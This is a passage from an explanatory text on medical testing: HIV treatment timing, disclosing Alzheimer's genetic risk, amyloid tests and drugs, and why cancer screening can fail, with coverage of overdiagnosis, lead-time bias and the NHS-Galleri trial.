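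From 1996 doctors combined three drugs, which makes resistance much less likely, and the US death rate from HIV fell by 47% in a single year. People who tested positive could now gain decades of life from treatment, but doctors still didn't know when patients without symptoms should start it. The early combinations had serious side effects, and from 2001 US guidelines advised most of these patients to wait until their CD4 count approached 350. In 2006 the CDC nevertheless recommended routine testing for everyone aged 13 to 64, because many people were learning of their infection only after their immune system was badly damaged.

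In 2015, the START trial settled the question of when to start HIV treatment. It randomly assigned 4,685 people with CD4 counts above 500 to begin treatment immediately or to wait until their count fell to 350 or they developed AIDS. In the immediate group, 42 people became seriously ill or died, compared with 96 in the group that waited. The World Health Organization then recommended treatment for everyone with HIV, whatever their count.

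By then researchers also knew that treatment protects others. In a trial of couples in which one partner had HIV, first results, published in 2011, showed that immediate treatment reduced transmission to the other partner by 96%. A positive test in 1985 had mostly benefited blood recipients, partners and infants, but thirty years later the person tested had as much reason to want the result as anyone else. A negative result had also become more useful, because in 2012 the FDA approved a daily pill that helps uninfected people avoid the virus.

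### Telling people about an Alzheimer's risk gene

One of the three common versions of the APOE gene, ε4, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Unlike the Huntington's mutation, it doesn't determine who gets the disease, since many carriers never develop dementia and many non-carriers do. When Robert Green and his colleagues began the REVEAL study in 2000, experts advised against testing healthy people, largely because they feared the emotional effects. There was the same concern about Huntington's testing, but most studies of it lacked a proper comparison group. Green, Roberts and colleagues (2009) created one in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* by withholding results from randomly chosen participants.

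Green and colleagues recruited adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's and no memory problems themselves. In a 90-minute session, a genetic counsellor told them that the test had limits and no medical benefit. All 162 who were randomised gave blood and received an estimate of their risk based on age, sex and family history. The 111 in one group also learned their genotype, and the 51 in the other did not. The researchers measured anxiety, depression and distress about the test over the following year, and treated a difference of five points as clinically meaningful.

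| Average score over the year | Told their genotype | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0 to 63) | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Depression (0 to 60) | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Distress about the test (0 to 75) | 6.9 | 7.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and for anxiety and depression the data ruled out a gap of five points. The 53 people who learned they carried ε4 did no worse on these scales than people who were not told their genotype, though they were more likely to describe the overall effect of learning it as negative. Those who learned they did not carry ε4 had the least distress about the test (4.8 points, against 8.5 for carriers). Some people clearly wanted the answer, since 16% of the group that did not receive it dropped out, compared with 5% of the others.

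The trial is good evidence that telling people their results can be safe when a counsellor does it carefully, but weaker evidence about results that arrive by email from a testing company. Green and colleagues screened out people with high anxiety or depression scores, and participants who were more distressed at the start also had more symptoms afterwards. Participants averaged nearly 17 years of education, and over 90% were white. Only 162 of the 301 people who took part in the first telephone interview were randomised.

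The test's value depends more on what participants did next. Chao, Roberts and colleagues report in *Health Behavior Changes After Genetic Risk Assessment for Alzheimer Disease* that carriers were more likely than non-carriers to say they had changed their diet, exercise, medicines or vitamins to ward off the disease. None of these steps had a proven effect on Alzheimer's at the time, so the changes show motivation more than benefit.

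A test result could reasonably affect financial planning. In *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's Disease And Its Impact On Insurance Purchasing Behavior*, Zick, Mathews and colleagues (2005) followed 148 of the participants for a year and found no significant differences in purchases of health, life or disability insurance. However, people who tested positive were 5.76 times more likely to have changed their long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help at home, than people who did not learn their genotype. Few people were involved, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

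For a carrier this is a sensible use of the information. It is a problem for insurers, because if high-risk people buy more cover and low-risk people buy less, premiums rise for everyone who stays insured. A 2008 US law stops health insurers and employers from using genetic results, but it does not cover long-term care, disability or life insurance.

### Finding amyloid in scans and blood

In Alzheimer's disease, the protein amyloid forms plaques between brain cells, and the protein tau forms tangles inside them. For most of the twentieth century, doctors could confirm these plaques and tangles only after death. An amyloid scan uses an injected, weakly radioactive tracer that sticks to the plaques and shows up on a PET scanner. Researchers express the result in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is typical of healthy young adults and 100 of people with mild Alzheimer's dementia.

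Scans are expensive, so companies developed blood tests for p-tau217, a form of tau that rises as amyloid builds up. The FDA cleared the first blood test for diagnosing Alzheimer's in May 2025, for people aged 55 and over with signs of the disease. In a study of 499 people with cognitive impairment, a brain scan or spinal fluid test confirmed 91.7% of the positive results and 97.3% of the negative ones. Fewer than 20% of people received no clear result. A p-tau217 test from Roche and Eli Lilly is also meant for people with cognitive impairment, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026).

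### What the first drugs achieve

Lecanemab and donanemab are antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* reports a trial in which 898 people received lecanemab and 897 a placebo. All had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia and confirmed amyloid. Researchers scored each person's thinking and daily functioning from 0 to 18, with higher scores meaning greater impairment. Over 18 months, the average score rose by 1.21 points in the lecanemab group and 1.66 in the placebo group, so the lecanemab group declined 27% less.

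Critics argue that patients and doctors may not notice a gap of 0.45 points. Supporters reply that it could widen with time, citing data from people who have stayed on the drug. Eisai and Biogen, the drug's makers, report in *New Five-Year Lecanemab Data from Clarity AD Study Long-Term Extension* (2026) that 61.9% of these patients had moved to a worse stage after five years, compared with 77.5% of similar patients in a separate observational study. Only 351 people had received five years of continuous treatment, and those who were doing badly or had side effects were more likely to stop, so the comparison is suggestive but much weaker evidence than the original trial.

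Donanemab's results are similar. Eli Lilly (2023) reported that patients taking it declined 35% less than those on placebo, and that 47% showed no decline after a year, against 29% on placebo. Patients can stop treatment once a scan shows that the plaques have gone. Amyloid then returns at only about 2.4 centiloids a year, according to Psychiatric Times' *Developments in Donanemab With Brandy Matthews, MD* (2026), in which a Lilly executive presents the company's data.

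Lecanemab and donanemab can both cause swelling or bleeding in the brain. Most cases cause no symptoms, but a few have been fatal. Swelling affected 13.5% of lecanemab patients in their first year and far fewer in later years, according to company figures in Inc. Russia (2026). In donanemab's main trial, the rate was 24%, and investigators attributed three deaths to the drug. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that a revised dosing schedule lowers the risk of swelling.

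The risk is highest in people with two copies of ε4, and the FDA advises doctors to test patients' APOE genotype before prescribing either drug. Knowing the genotype had no medical use in REVEAL, but it now helps patients decide whether to accept treatment.

### Should people without symptoms be tested for Alzheimer's?

Professional advice is still against testing people with normal cognition. The Alzheimer's Association's 2024 diagnostic criteria recommend it only as part of research, and the association's 2025 guideline on blood tests covers patients with cognitive impairment in specialist care. Eli Lilly acknowledges in *Lilly to present Alzheimer's disease diagnostic and therapeutic research at AAIC 2026* (2026) that neither blood tests nor amyloid scans are currently indicated for unimpaired people. Lecanemab is likewise approved only for mild cognitive impairment and mild dementia,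 according to Eisai's *FDA Approves LEQEMBI IQLIK® (lecanemab-irmb) Subcutaneous Injection as an Initiation Dose* (2026).

A positive Alzheimer's test in a healthy person is hard to interpret. Sperling (2026) says in *Can we detect and treat Alzheimer's disease a decade before dementia?* that a third of people over 65 have biological signs of the disease, and that many of them will die of something else before they have symptoms. But more than half of people with the highest levels of these markers developed cognitive impairment or dementia within five years. The Alzheimer's Association's criteria define the disease by its biology, so a healthy person with amyloid already has it. A rival international group calls such a person "at risk", partly to spare people a frightening diagnosis of a disease that may never affect them.

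Positive results from blood tests will also be less reliable in this group. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive predictive value of 90% when half the people tested have amyloid, but 79% among healthy older volunteers, about 30% of whom have it.

The advice could change if treatment before symptoms works. Sperling, who leads prevention trials and discloses consulting fees from several drug companies, argues that patients get the current drugs too late. Amyloid starts to build up more than a decade before symptoms, and removing it does less good once tau has spread through the brain. In the donanemab and lecanemab trials, people who started with less tau or amyloid did better, but this finding comes from subgroup comparisons, which can mislead.

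The first large test of her idea failed. In the A4 study, cognitively normal people aged 65 to 85 with raised amyloid received the antibody solanezumab or a placebo for four and a half years, and both groups declined equally. Solanezumab is a weaker drug at removing plaques, so the result does not rule out success with the newer ones. Two trials are now testing them:

| Trial | Drug | Participants | Expected result |
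|---|---|---|---|
| TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 | Donanemab | People aged 55 to 80 with normal cognition and a positive p-tau test | By August 2027 |
| AHEAD 3-45 | Lecanemab | People with normal cognition and 20 to 40 centiloids (A3) or more than 40 (A45) | 2028 |

These dates come from Sperling. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)* lists 2,996 participants, about 800 of them in an added safety study of a different dosing schedule. The US trial registry gave a later completion date, November 2027, according to AI Analytics' record of the same title. AHEAD 3-45 has an A3 group of about 400 people, in which researchers will judge the drug by changes in amyloid, and an A45 group of about 1,000, in which the main measure is cognition. Neither trial had reported results by November 2026.

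### What the tests contributed to the treatments

An early test may also be worth having because it helps researchers develop a treatment, as is well documented for Alzheimer's. Early trials of anti-amyloid drugs chose patients by their symptoms, and scans later showed that some had no amyloid for the drug to remove. Sperling lists selecting patients with confirmed amyloid among the reasons later trials succeeded.

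Prevention trials depend on the tests even more, because healthy volunteers have no symptoms to select by. To fill the A4 study, researchers screened over 15,000 people by telephone or online and scanned 4,486 of them. They found raised amyloid in 1,323 and enrolled 1,169 (NBER conference slides). Blood tests have since made recruitment cheaper. According to Eisai, they cut the share of volunteers who failed screening for the AHEAD 3-45 trial from over 70% to under 30% (Patient Care Online, 2024). That means scanning fewer than one and a half people for each one enrolled, down from more than three.

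Scans also gave researchers a faster way to measure whether a drug was working. The FDA first granted lecanemab accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque, according to The Orlando Times' *The AHEAD Study Is Testing Lecanemab At The Stage Of Preclinical Alzheimer's*. It granted full approval after a larger trial showed a clinical benefit. But clearing plaque does not guarantee such a benefit. In 2021 the FDA approved another antibody, aducanumab, on the same kind of evidence, although its two main trials had conflicting results on whether it helped patients. Its maker abandoned the drug in 2024.

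Even the failed A4 trial improved knowledge of the disease. Researchers also followed people whose scans showed no raised amyloid. Their cognition did not decline during the trial, while that of the placebo group, who had raised amyloid, did. The comparison helped establish that raised amyloid in a healthy person predicts cognitive decline, and it helped researchers estimate how many participants later trials would need and how long those trials should run.

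The HIV antibody test contributed less to the first drug, AZT, than one might infer from the dates. The AZT trial recruited people who were already ill, whom doctors could recognise by their symptoms. Both the test and the drug depended on the isolation of the virus in 1983 and 1984, which let scientists look for antibodies and try out compounds in the laboratory.

Once researchers began studying healthy people, they needed the test to find participants for trials such as Concorde and START. They also used it to learn how quickly infection led to AIDS. In San Francisco, researchers tested blood that gay men had given for hepatitis studies from 1978 onwards, worked out when each man had become infected and found that about half developed AIDS within ten years. The antibody test could not measure a drug's effect, however, because antibodies remain in the blood during treatment. Researchers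 used CD4 counts instead, but these could mislead. In Concorde, immediate AZT kept the counts higher without keeping more people alive. Tests for the amount of virus in the blood, which became available in the mid-1990s, were a better guide.

Other contributions are plausible but harder to trace. REVEAL may have made ethics committees more willing to let prevention trials tell healthy volunteers their amyloid results, though the A4 researchers still ran their own study of how volunteers reacted. People who knew they had HIV had a strong reason to campaign for faster drug trials, but many campaigners were already ill or had not taken the test. Someone who took an anonymous test in 1986 and told nobody added nothing to research, because scientists could not follow them up.

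## Why can finding a cancer earlier fail to help the patient?

Cancer seems an easier case than Huntington's or Alzheimer's because treatment often works. Surgeons can remove many small tumours, and patients generally do better if the disease has not spread. Doctors describe the spread in stages, from stage I (a small tumour confined to one organ) to stage IV (cancer that has reached distant parts of the body). Some programmes that screen healthy people to catch tumours at stage I save lives. In several large trials, however, doctors found more cancers, or found them sooner, but the screened group had as many cancer deaths as the unscreened group.

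### Why survival figures mislead

Doctors often summarise a cancer's outlook by five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. Screening can raise this figure without helping anyone. Suppose a man's cancer becomes detectable at 62, causes symptoms at 67 and kills him at 70. Doctors would diagnose him three years before his death without screening and eight years before it with screening. In a group of men exactly like him, screening raises five-year survival from 0% to 100%, yet every man still dies at 70, having known about his cancer for five years longer. Epidemiologists call this distortion lead-time bias, after the "lead time" by which the test brings the diagnosis forward.

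The Mayo Lung Project, a US trial that began in the 1970s, showed the same pattern in real patients. Researchers randomly assigned about 9,200 male smokers either to chest X-rays and sputum tests every four months or to the usual advice to have both tests once a year. Among the men who developed lung cancer, about a third of those in the frequently tested group survived five years, roughly twice the share in the other group. But lung cancer killed 3.2 men per 1,000 each year in the frequently tested group and 3.0 in the other.

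Length bias also makes screening look more effective than it is. Suppose that each year 100 people develop a fast-growing cancer that a test can detect for one year before symptoms appear, and 100 develop a slow-growing cancer that it can detect for four years. On any given day, 100 people have a detectable fast cancer and 400 have a detectable slow one, so a single round of screening finds four slow cancers for every fast one. If the fast cancer kills 80% of its patients and the slow one kills 20%, then 32% of the people with screen-detected cancers will die of them, compared with 50% of patients diagnosed from symptoms. Patients diagnosed by screening do better even if earlier treatment has no effect.

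Researchers avoid both errors by randomly assigning people to screening or no screening and counting cancer deaths in each whole group from the day of assignment. An earlier diagnosis does not change that starting date, and a slow cancer that kills nobody adds nothing to the count. According to *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, cancer mortality is the established measure of success in screening trials, though researchers may also count new cases when a test can prevent the disease. Counting deaths from all causes would also include people killed by unnecessary treatment, but any one cancer causes such a small share of all deaths that the trial would have to be far larger.

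### How researchers estimate overdiagnosis

Some cancers never cause harm because they shrink or stop growing. Others grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. The diagnosis is correct in these cases, but doctors usually cannot tell that the cancer is harmless. If they treat it and the patient stays well, doctor and patient may both conclude that the test saved a life.

Researchers can nevertheless count overdiagnosed cancers in a group. Screening brings diagnoses forward, so the screened group has more cancers at first. Once screening stops, the unscreened group should catch up as the same cancers start to cause symptoms. Any excess that remains after many years is an estimate of overdiagnosis. Here is an invented example with 10,000 people in each group:

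| Cancers diagnosed | Screened | Not screened |
|---|---|---|
| During ten years of screening | 400 | 300 |
| In the ten years afterwards | 260 | 340 |
| Total | 660 | 640 |

An analyst who stopped counting when screening ended would report 100 excess cancers, a quarter of those in the screened group. Ten years later the excess is only 20. That is 3% of all the cancers found in the screened group by then, and 5% of those diagnosed during the screening years. If the test itself found 200 of the cancers, it is 10% of the screen-detected ones.

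Published estimates of overdiagnosis differ for the same reasons. Researchers on the US National Lung Screening Trial, which compared CT scans with chest X-rays, first estimated that about 18% of the lung cancers found by CT were overdiagnosed. After 11 years of follow-up, their estimate was about 3%. For breast cancer, an independent UK review in 2012 used the same trials to produce two estimates of overdiagnosis: 11% of all the cancers that women invited to screening developed over the long term, and 19% of those diagnosed during the screening years.

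Without a trial, analysts have to estimate how many cancers there would have been if nobody had been screened. In 2012 Puliti and colleagues reviewed European studies of breast screening and found estimates of overdiagnosis from 0% to 54%. Those that adjusted for lead time and for women's underlying risk ranged from 1% to 10%.

### Finding cancers that were mostly harmless

South Korea's national cancer screening programme, which started in 1999, did not cover the thyroid, but many clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound as an extra for $30 to $50. In 2014, Ahn, Kim and Welch reported that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the 1993 rate. Doctors diagnosed more than 40,000 people in 2011. Fewer than 400 people a year were dying of the disease, and the death rate had barely changed.

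Overdiagnosis explains these figures much better than the alternative, although they don't come from a randomised trial. The alternative is that a real 15-fold rise in cancer coincided with treatment that improved just enough to keep deaths from rising. Nearly all the new cases were papillary cancers, and pathologists find small papillary cancers in as many as a third of adults who died of other causes. The treatment harmed patients. Almost all of them had surgery, and about two thirds had the whole thyroid removed and so needed hormone tablets for life. About 11% of surgical patients had lasting problems controlling their calcium levels, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. After a group of Korean doctors publicly criticised the scans in 2014, thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year.

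Japan had a similar experience with infants. Neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of developing nerve tissue, releases substances that a urine test can detect. In the mid-1980s, Japan began testing babies nationwide at about six months. The babies whose cancer the test found had excellent survival rates, but survival would also be high among babies whose tumours were going to disappear on their own. Two large studies compared screened and unscreened babies to test whether screening prevented deaths.

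In Quebec, researchers offered the test at three weeks and six months to all of the roughly 477,000 children born between 1989 and 1994, and 92% took part. Doctors diagnosed 118 cases of neuroblastoma when they expected about 55, yet the death rate was no lower than in Ontario, which did not screen. German researchers tested children at a later age, hoping to catch more of the dangerous tumours. Between 1995 and 2000 they tested nearly 1.5 million children at about one year old and found 149 cancers. The rate of stage IV disease was 3.7 per 100,000 children in the screened group and 3.8 in the unscreened group, and the death rates were 1.3 and 1.2. The researchers estimated that about two thirds of the cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed.

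Many neuroblastomas in babies regress without treatment, while the lethal form usually appears in older children and seems to develop too quickly for a single early test to catch. As a result, parents of screened babies accepted surgery, and sometimes chemotherapy, for tumours that often needed neither. Japan decided in 2003 to end its national screening programme. Some still criticise the decision because in 2008 Hiyama and colleagues found fewer neuroblastoma deaths among Japanese children born in the screening years than among those born earlier. However, treatment also improved over that period, a problem the Quebec and German studies avoided by comparing children born in the same years.

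### Prostate screening prevents some deaths

Prostate screening is a harder case because it prevents deaths but also finds many harmless cancers. The PSA test measures a protein that the prostate releases into the blood, often in larger amounts when a man has cancer. The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer assigned about 162,000 men aged 55 to 69, in eight countries, either to repeated invitations for PSA tests or to no invitation. In 2025 Roobol and colleagues published results after a median follow-up of 23 years. Prostate cancer had killed 1.4% of the invited men and 1.6% of the others, a relative reduction of 13%. Doctors had diagnosed 27 more prostate cancers per 1,000 men in the invited group than in the other group.

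Earlier reports from the trial gave a less favourable balance:

| Years of follow-up | Men invited per death prevented | Extra men diagnosed per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,410 | 48 |
| 13 | 781 | 27 |
| 16 | 570 | 18 |
| 23 | 456 | 12 |

The ratio improves because prostate cancer usually takes many years to kill, so the prevented deaths appear late, while diagnoses in the uninvited group partly catch up. They won't catch up much more, because the surviving men are now at least 78, and a man whose harmless cancer is still undiagnosed at that age may never learn of it. Whether one prevented death justifies 12 extra diagnoses depends largely on how doctors treat those 12 men.

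A large US trial of PSA screening found no reduction in prostate cancer deaths, but most men in its control group had PSA tests anyway. The trial therefore compared more screening with slightly less, which can hide both the benefit of screening and the overdiagnosis it causes.

### Finding ovarian cancer earlier without preventing deaths

Ovarian cancer, unlike thyroid cancer, is usually lethal, and doctors often find it late, so earlier detection should have a good chance of helping. The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) enrolled over 202,000 women aged 50 to 74 between 2001 and 2005. A quarter had a yearly blood test for the protein CA125, followed by an ultrasound if the level was rising. Another quarter had a yearly ultrasound, and half had no screening.

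The blood test led to earlier diagnoses. After a median of 16 years, women in the blood test group had 39% more stage I and II cancers than unscreened women, and 24.5% fewer stage IV cancers. But ovarian cancer killed 0.6% of the women in each of the three groups. Yearly ultrasound did not lower the death rate either, and it caused about 50 unnecessary operations for every 10,000 scans, compared with 14 for every 10,000 rounds of the blood test.

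Earlier diagnosis in UKCTOCS may have failed to reduce deaths because the cancers that the test caught early were the less aggressive ones, which doctors could have treated successfully later. Other cancers may already have spread too far for the available treatment, even though surgeons classed them as early. The trial could not distinguish between these explanations, but it showed that screening can cut stage IV diagnoses by about a quarter without changing the death rate.

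### The NHS-Galleri trial

Multi-cancer blood tests are meant to find the many cancers that have no screening programme. Tumours shed DNA fragments into the blood, and chemical tags on these fragments form different patterns from those on healthy DNA. Galleri, a test made by the US company GRAIL, uses machine learning to recognise these patterns and predict which organ the cancer is in. GRAIL has sold the test in the US since 2021 without FDA approval, for nearly $1,000, according to HealthDay's *FDA Panel Narrowly Backs Multi-Cancer Blood Test Despite Doubts It Works* (2026).

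*Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives the main results of a large randomised trial that GRAIL funded in England's National Health Service (NHS). Volunteers aged 50 to 77 gave blood up to three times, a year apart. A laboratory tested the samples of one group and stored those of the other. Participants heard from a nurse only if their test was positive, and NHS doctors then looked for cancer. Everyone could continue with usual NHS screening.

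Reports of the trial's size vary slightly. The trial invited nearly 1.5 million people, of whom 142,826 consented. Of those, 142,250 gave a first blood sample and entered the randomised comparison, so 142,250 is the right figure for judging the results. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* gives 142,942, as did some news coverage of the May 2026 conference where the team presented the full results. That figure is not used in the trial's main papers and may come from an earlier count. The difference is less than 0.5% and affects no conclusion.

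The researchers chose as their main measure the number of people with a stage III or IV diagnosis of any of 12 cancers that together cause over 60% of cancer deaths. They expected the test to cut it by about 20%. It did not fall. There were 706 such people in the tested group and 688 in the other, a rate ratio of 1.03 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.14. The data are therefore compatible with anything from an 8% reduction to a 14% increase. A second count, which assigns each person a single stage, gives the detail:

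| Stage at diagnosis (12 cancers) | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| I or II | 647 | 559 |
| III | 360 | 287 |
| IV | 341 | 394 |

Over the whole trial, the rate of stage IV diagnoses was 14% lower in the tested group, with a confidence interval from a 26% reduction to no difference. The reduction grew each round, from 9% to 22% to 26%. The researchers had planned to stop formal statistical testing if the main measure failed, so they present the stage IV result as descriptive.

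#### The sponsor's reading

GRAIL (2026) headlined its May announcement with the fall in stage IV cancers. Harpal Kumar, the company's chief scientific officer, argued that the test had caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have been found at stage IV, and had found other stage III cancers before equivalent ones were detected in the untested group. He expects late-stage cancers in the untested group to increase with longer follow-up.

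The figures for each round fit this account. In the first round, when the test was finding cancers that had built up undetected over years, the rate of stage III and IV diagnoses was 19% higher in the tested group. It was 5% lower in the second round and 12% lower in the third, although chance could explain each of these differences. Fewer people in the tested group learned of their cancer through an emergency (225, compared with 286), which is often linked to worse survival.

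The Hindustan Times opinion piece *A Grail Cancer Test for the FDA* supports the test by citing five-year survival for colon cancer, which is 64% at stage III and 11% at stage IV. This comparison overstates the likely gain from earlier detection, because part of the gap is lead time and a cancer that was about to spread may be more aggressive than the average stage III tumour. Still, surgery often cures stage III colon cancer, while far fewer patients with stage III ovarian cancer can be cured. UKCTOCS is therefore a reason for caution about Galleri, but it does not settle whether the test works.

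#### The critics' reading

Richard Houlston, a cancer geneticist at the Institute of Cancer Research in London, objected to GRAIL's first summary of the results, arguing in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from GRAIL on the topline findings* that an increase in early-stage diagnoses can reflect overdiagnosis or slow-growing disease. After the full results came out, he called the company's explanation for the extra stage III cancers "entirely speculative". He also warned that follow-up scans and biopsies would take capacity from patients with symptoms.

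Overdiagnosis remains possible. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 3,637 people in the tested group, 237 (7%) more than the 3,400 in the untested group. Sasieni and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate overdiagnosis from earlier diagnosis. They think overdiagnosis is unlikely because in earlier studies people with positive tests survived about as long as other patients with similar cancers. If the number of diagnoses in the untested group catches up over the next few years, the evidence against overdiagnosis will be much stronger.

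The test did fairly well on false alarms. Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* that 937 of the 1,801 positive results (52%) led to a cancer diagnosis. By comparison, 6% of people whom NHS doctors refer urgently for suspected cancer turn out to have it, according to Nitzan Rosenfeld, director of the Barts Cancer Institute, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results*.

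Missed cancers are a bigger problem. The Galleri blood test detected 31% of the cancers diagnosed within a year of the blood sample. Its detection rate ranged from 89% for liver and bile duct cancers to 2.5% for melanomas. Philip Castle of the US National Cancer Institute told an FDA panel that people with a negative result could gain a false sense of security, according to WVIA's *FDA advisory panel recommends a first* (2026). The trial could not measure that effect because the researchers did not send participants their negative results.

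#### What regulators have decided so far

On 23 September 2026, the FDA panel voted 6 to 4 that the test is effective and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks. Panel member Victor van Berkel said his yes vote was perhaps "a hopeful [vote] rather than an accurate one". Patients told the panel that the test had saved their lives. Some may be right, but a person whose cancer was harmless, or would have been equally curable a year later, would sincerely say the same.

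The panel recommended that GRAIL not describe the test as "early" detection in its marketing. *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) quotes the editorial published with the trial as giving "an unambiguous 'no'" to population-wide screening based on these results. Anthony Letai, the National Cancer Institute's director, also considers the data too weak to support widespread use, according to The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026). GRAIL expects the FDA's decision by early 2027, and Congress has agreed that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, can pay for multi-cancer tests that the FDA approves.

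The NHS in England had already declined to start a large pilot alongside the trial. NHS England's *An update on the ongoing NHS-Galleri trial* says the first-year data were not compelling enough, but adds that such data often differ from a trial's final results.

#### What the mortality data will add

The researchers will first repeat the stage comparison with 12 more months of data, which will test Kumar's prediction. They then plan to compare cancer deaths three and six years after the final visits. Those visits ended in July 2024, so the analyses should cover deaths up to 2027 and 2030. Deaths are a better measure than stage because neither lead time nor overdiagnosis can make a death rate look better.

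Even so, the mortality results may be inconclusive, because the trial is too small to detect a modest difference in deaths. The gap in stage IV diagnoses is 55 people, with about 71,000 in each group. If earlier treatment saved 20 of those 55, chance variation among the hundreds of cancer deaths in each group could easily hide the difference. Testing the control group's stored blood later may help, because researchers could then compare deaths only among people in each group whose blood was positive, leaving out the many deaths from cancers that the test cannot detect.

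Rosenfeld defends measuring cancer stage instead of deaths as a compromise. He says a trial designed to measure deaths would take close to two decades, and the test would probably be obsolete by the end. How well stage can substitute for deaths seems to depend on the cancer. In a 2024 comparison of 41 screening trials, Feng and colleagues found that reductions in late-stage disease closely tracked reductions in deaths for lung cancer but not for bowel or prostate cancer.

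### Why lung and bowel screening work

The National Lung Screening Trial assigned more than 53,000 current and former heavy smokers to three yearly screenings with either low-dose CT or chest X-ray, and the CT group had 20% fewer lung cancer deaths. A Dutch-Belgian trial, NELSON, compared CT screening with no screening and found 24% fewer lung cancer deaths among the screened men after ten years.

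The Mayo Lung Project had failed to reduce deaths from the same disease with X-ray screening. A CT scan can show much smaller tumours than an X-ray can, at a size when surgeons can often remove them completely. Lung cancer is also rarely harmless in heavy smokers, and doctors in the CT trial screened only people at high risk, so even a modest benefit for each cancer they found prevented many deaths.

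Lung screening worked despite its many false alarms. About 96% of the positive CT scans in the US trial turned out not to be cancer, compared with 48% of Galleri's positives, but doctors resolved most of them with another scan. As long as false alarms are cheap and safe to check, whether a screening test saves lives depends more on what happens to the people with true positives than on the number of false alarms.

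Bowel screening works differently, because doctors can prevent the cancer as well as find it. Most bowel cancers develop from polyps, small growths that take years to become dangerous, and a doctor can usually remove them during the examination. In a UK trial of about 170,000 people, researchers invited one group for a single examination of the lower bowel between the ages of 55 and 64. After 21 years, that group had 24% fewer bowel cancers and 25% fewer deaths from them than the uninvited group. Most polyps would never have become cancer, so doctors removed many needlessly, but removing a polyp is minor compared with an operation for cancer.

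### Separating diagnosis from treatment

Most of the harm from overdiagnosis comes from the treatment that follows, so doctors can reduce that harm without giving up the test. For a cancer that looks low-risk, they can offer active surveillance, which means regular checks, with treatment only if the cancer grows or starts to look more dangerous. The patient still has the worry of a diagnosis but may never need the operation.

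The best evidence comes from ProtecT, a British trial of men whose prostate cancer had been found by PSA testing and had not spread. Researchers randomly assigned 1,643 men to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring, in which doctors mainly tracked PSA levels. Hamdy and colleagues reported the 15-year results in 2023:

| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
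| Cancer spread to distant sites | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

Chance could explain the differences in deaths but not the difference in how often the cancer spread, so delaying treatment did some harm. Immediate treatment also did harm. Six months after the trial began, 46% of the men assigned to surgery were using pads for leaking urine, compared with 4% of those assigned to monitoring. In the surgery group, 12% had erections firm enough for sex, compared with 52% of the monitoring group.

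Monitoring often only postponed treatment. By 15 years, 61% of the monitored men in ProtecT had had surgery or radiotherapy, some because their cancer had changed and some probably because they were anxious. About a quarter were alive and had never been treated for prostate cancer. Surveillance is stricter today because doctors add MRI scans and repeat biopsies, which should catch dangerous changes sooner.

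Among US men with low-risk prostate cancer in a large urology registry, the share choosing surveillance over immediate treatment rose from 27% in 2014 to 60% in 2021. Many men in the European screening trial had immediate treatment. If most of the 12 extra men diagnosed for each prevented death could safely avoid surgery, the same test would do much less harm. Doctors can also avoid some of the diagnoses. In a Swedish trial, Hugosson and colleagues took biopsies only when an MRI scan showed something suspicious, and found about half as many insignificant cancers as with routine biopsies for raised PSA. However, they found a small number of significant cancers later or missed them.

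Doctors at Kuma Hospital in Japan have offered to monitor very small thyroid cancers instead of operating immediately since 1993, before the surge in Korea. In a report on 1,235 of these patients, about 8% had noticeable tumour growth within ten years, and about 4% had cancer appear in their lymph nodes. None had died of thyroid cancer, so although the patients were not randomly assigned, immediate surgery could have saved few lives, if any.

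The same question arises in breast screening with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Women rarely learned they had it before mammograms became common. Some cases become invasive cancer and many do not, but surgeons have usually operated regardless, often with radiotherapy afterwards.

The COMET trial tested whether women with low-risk DCIS could safely put off surgery. Hwang and colleagues assigned 957 US women to either usual care, meaning surgery with or without radiotherapy, or monitoring with regular mammograms. In 2024 they reported that after two years, 5.9% of the usual-care group and 4.2% of the monitoring group had invasive cancer in the affected breast. The trial was designed to determine whether monitoring was worse by more than five percentage points, and the results comfortably ruled that out.

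Several limitations weaken this result. Many women did not follow their assignment, and only 264 of the 473 in the usual-care group had surgery in the period analysed. Surgeons found some of that group's invasive cancers by operating, and similar cancers in the monitored women may have gone undetected. About 70% of the monitored women took hormone-blocking drugs, which can hold back this kind of disease, so COMET did not test leaving DCIS entirely untreated. The result also covers only two years, and DCIS can take a decade or more to become invasive. The researchers are still following the women.

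## How did medicine decide which conditions to screen for?

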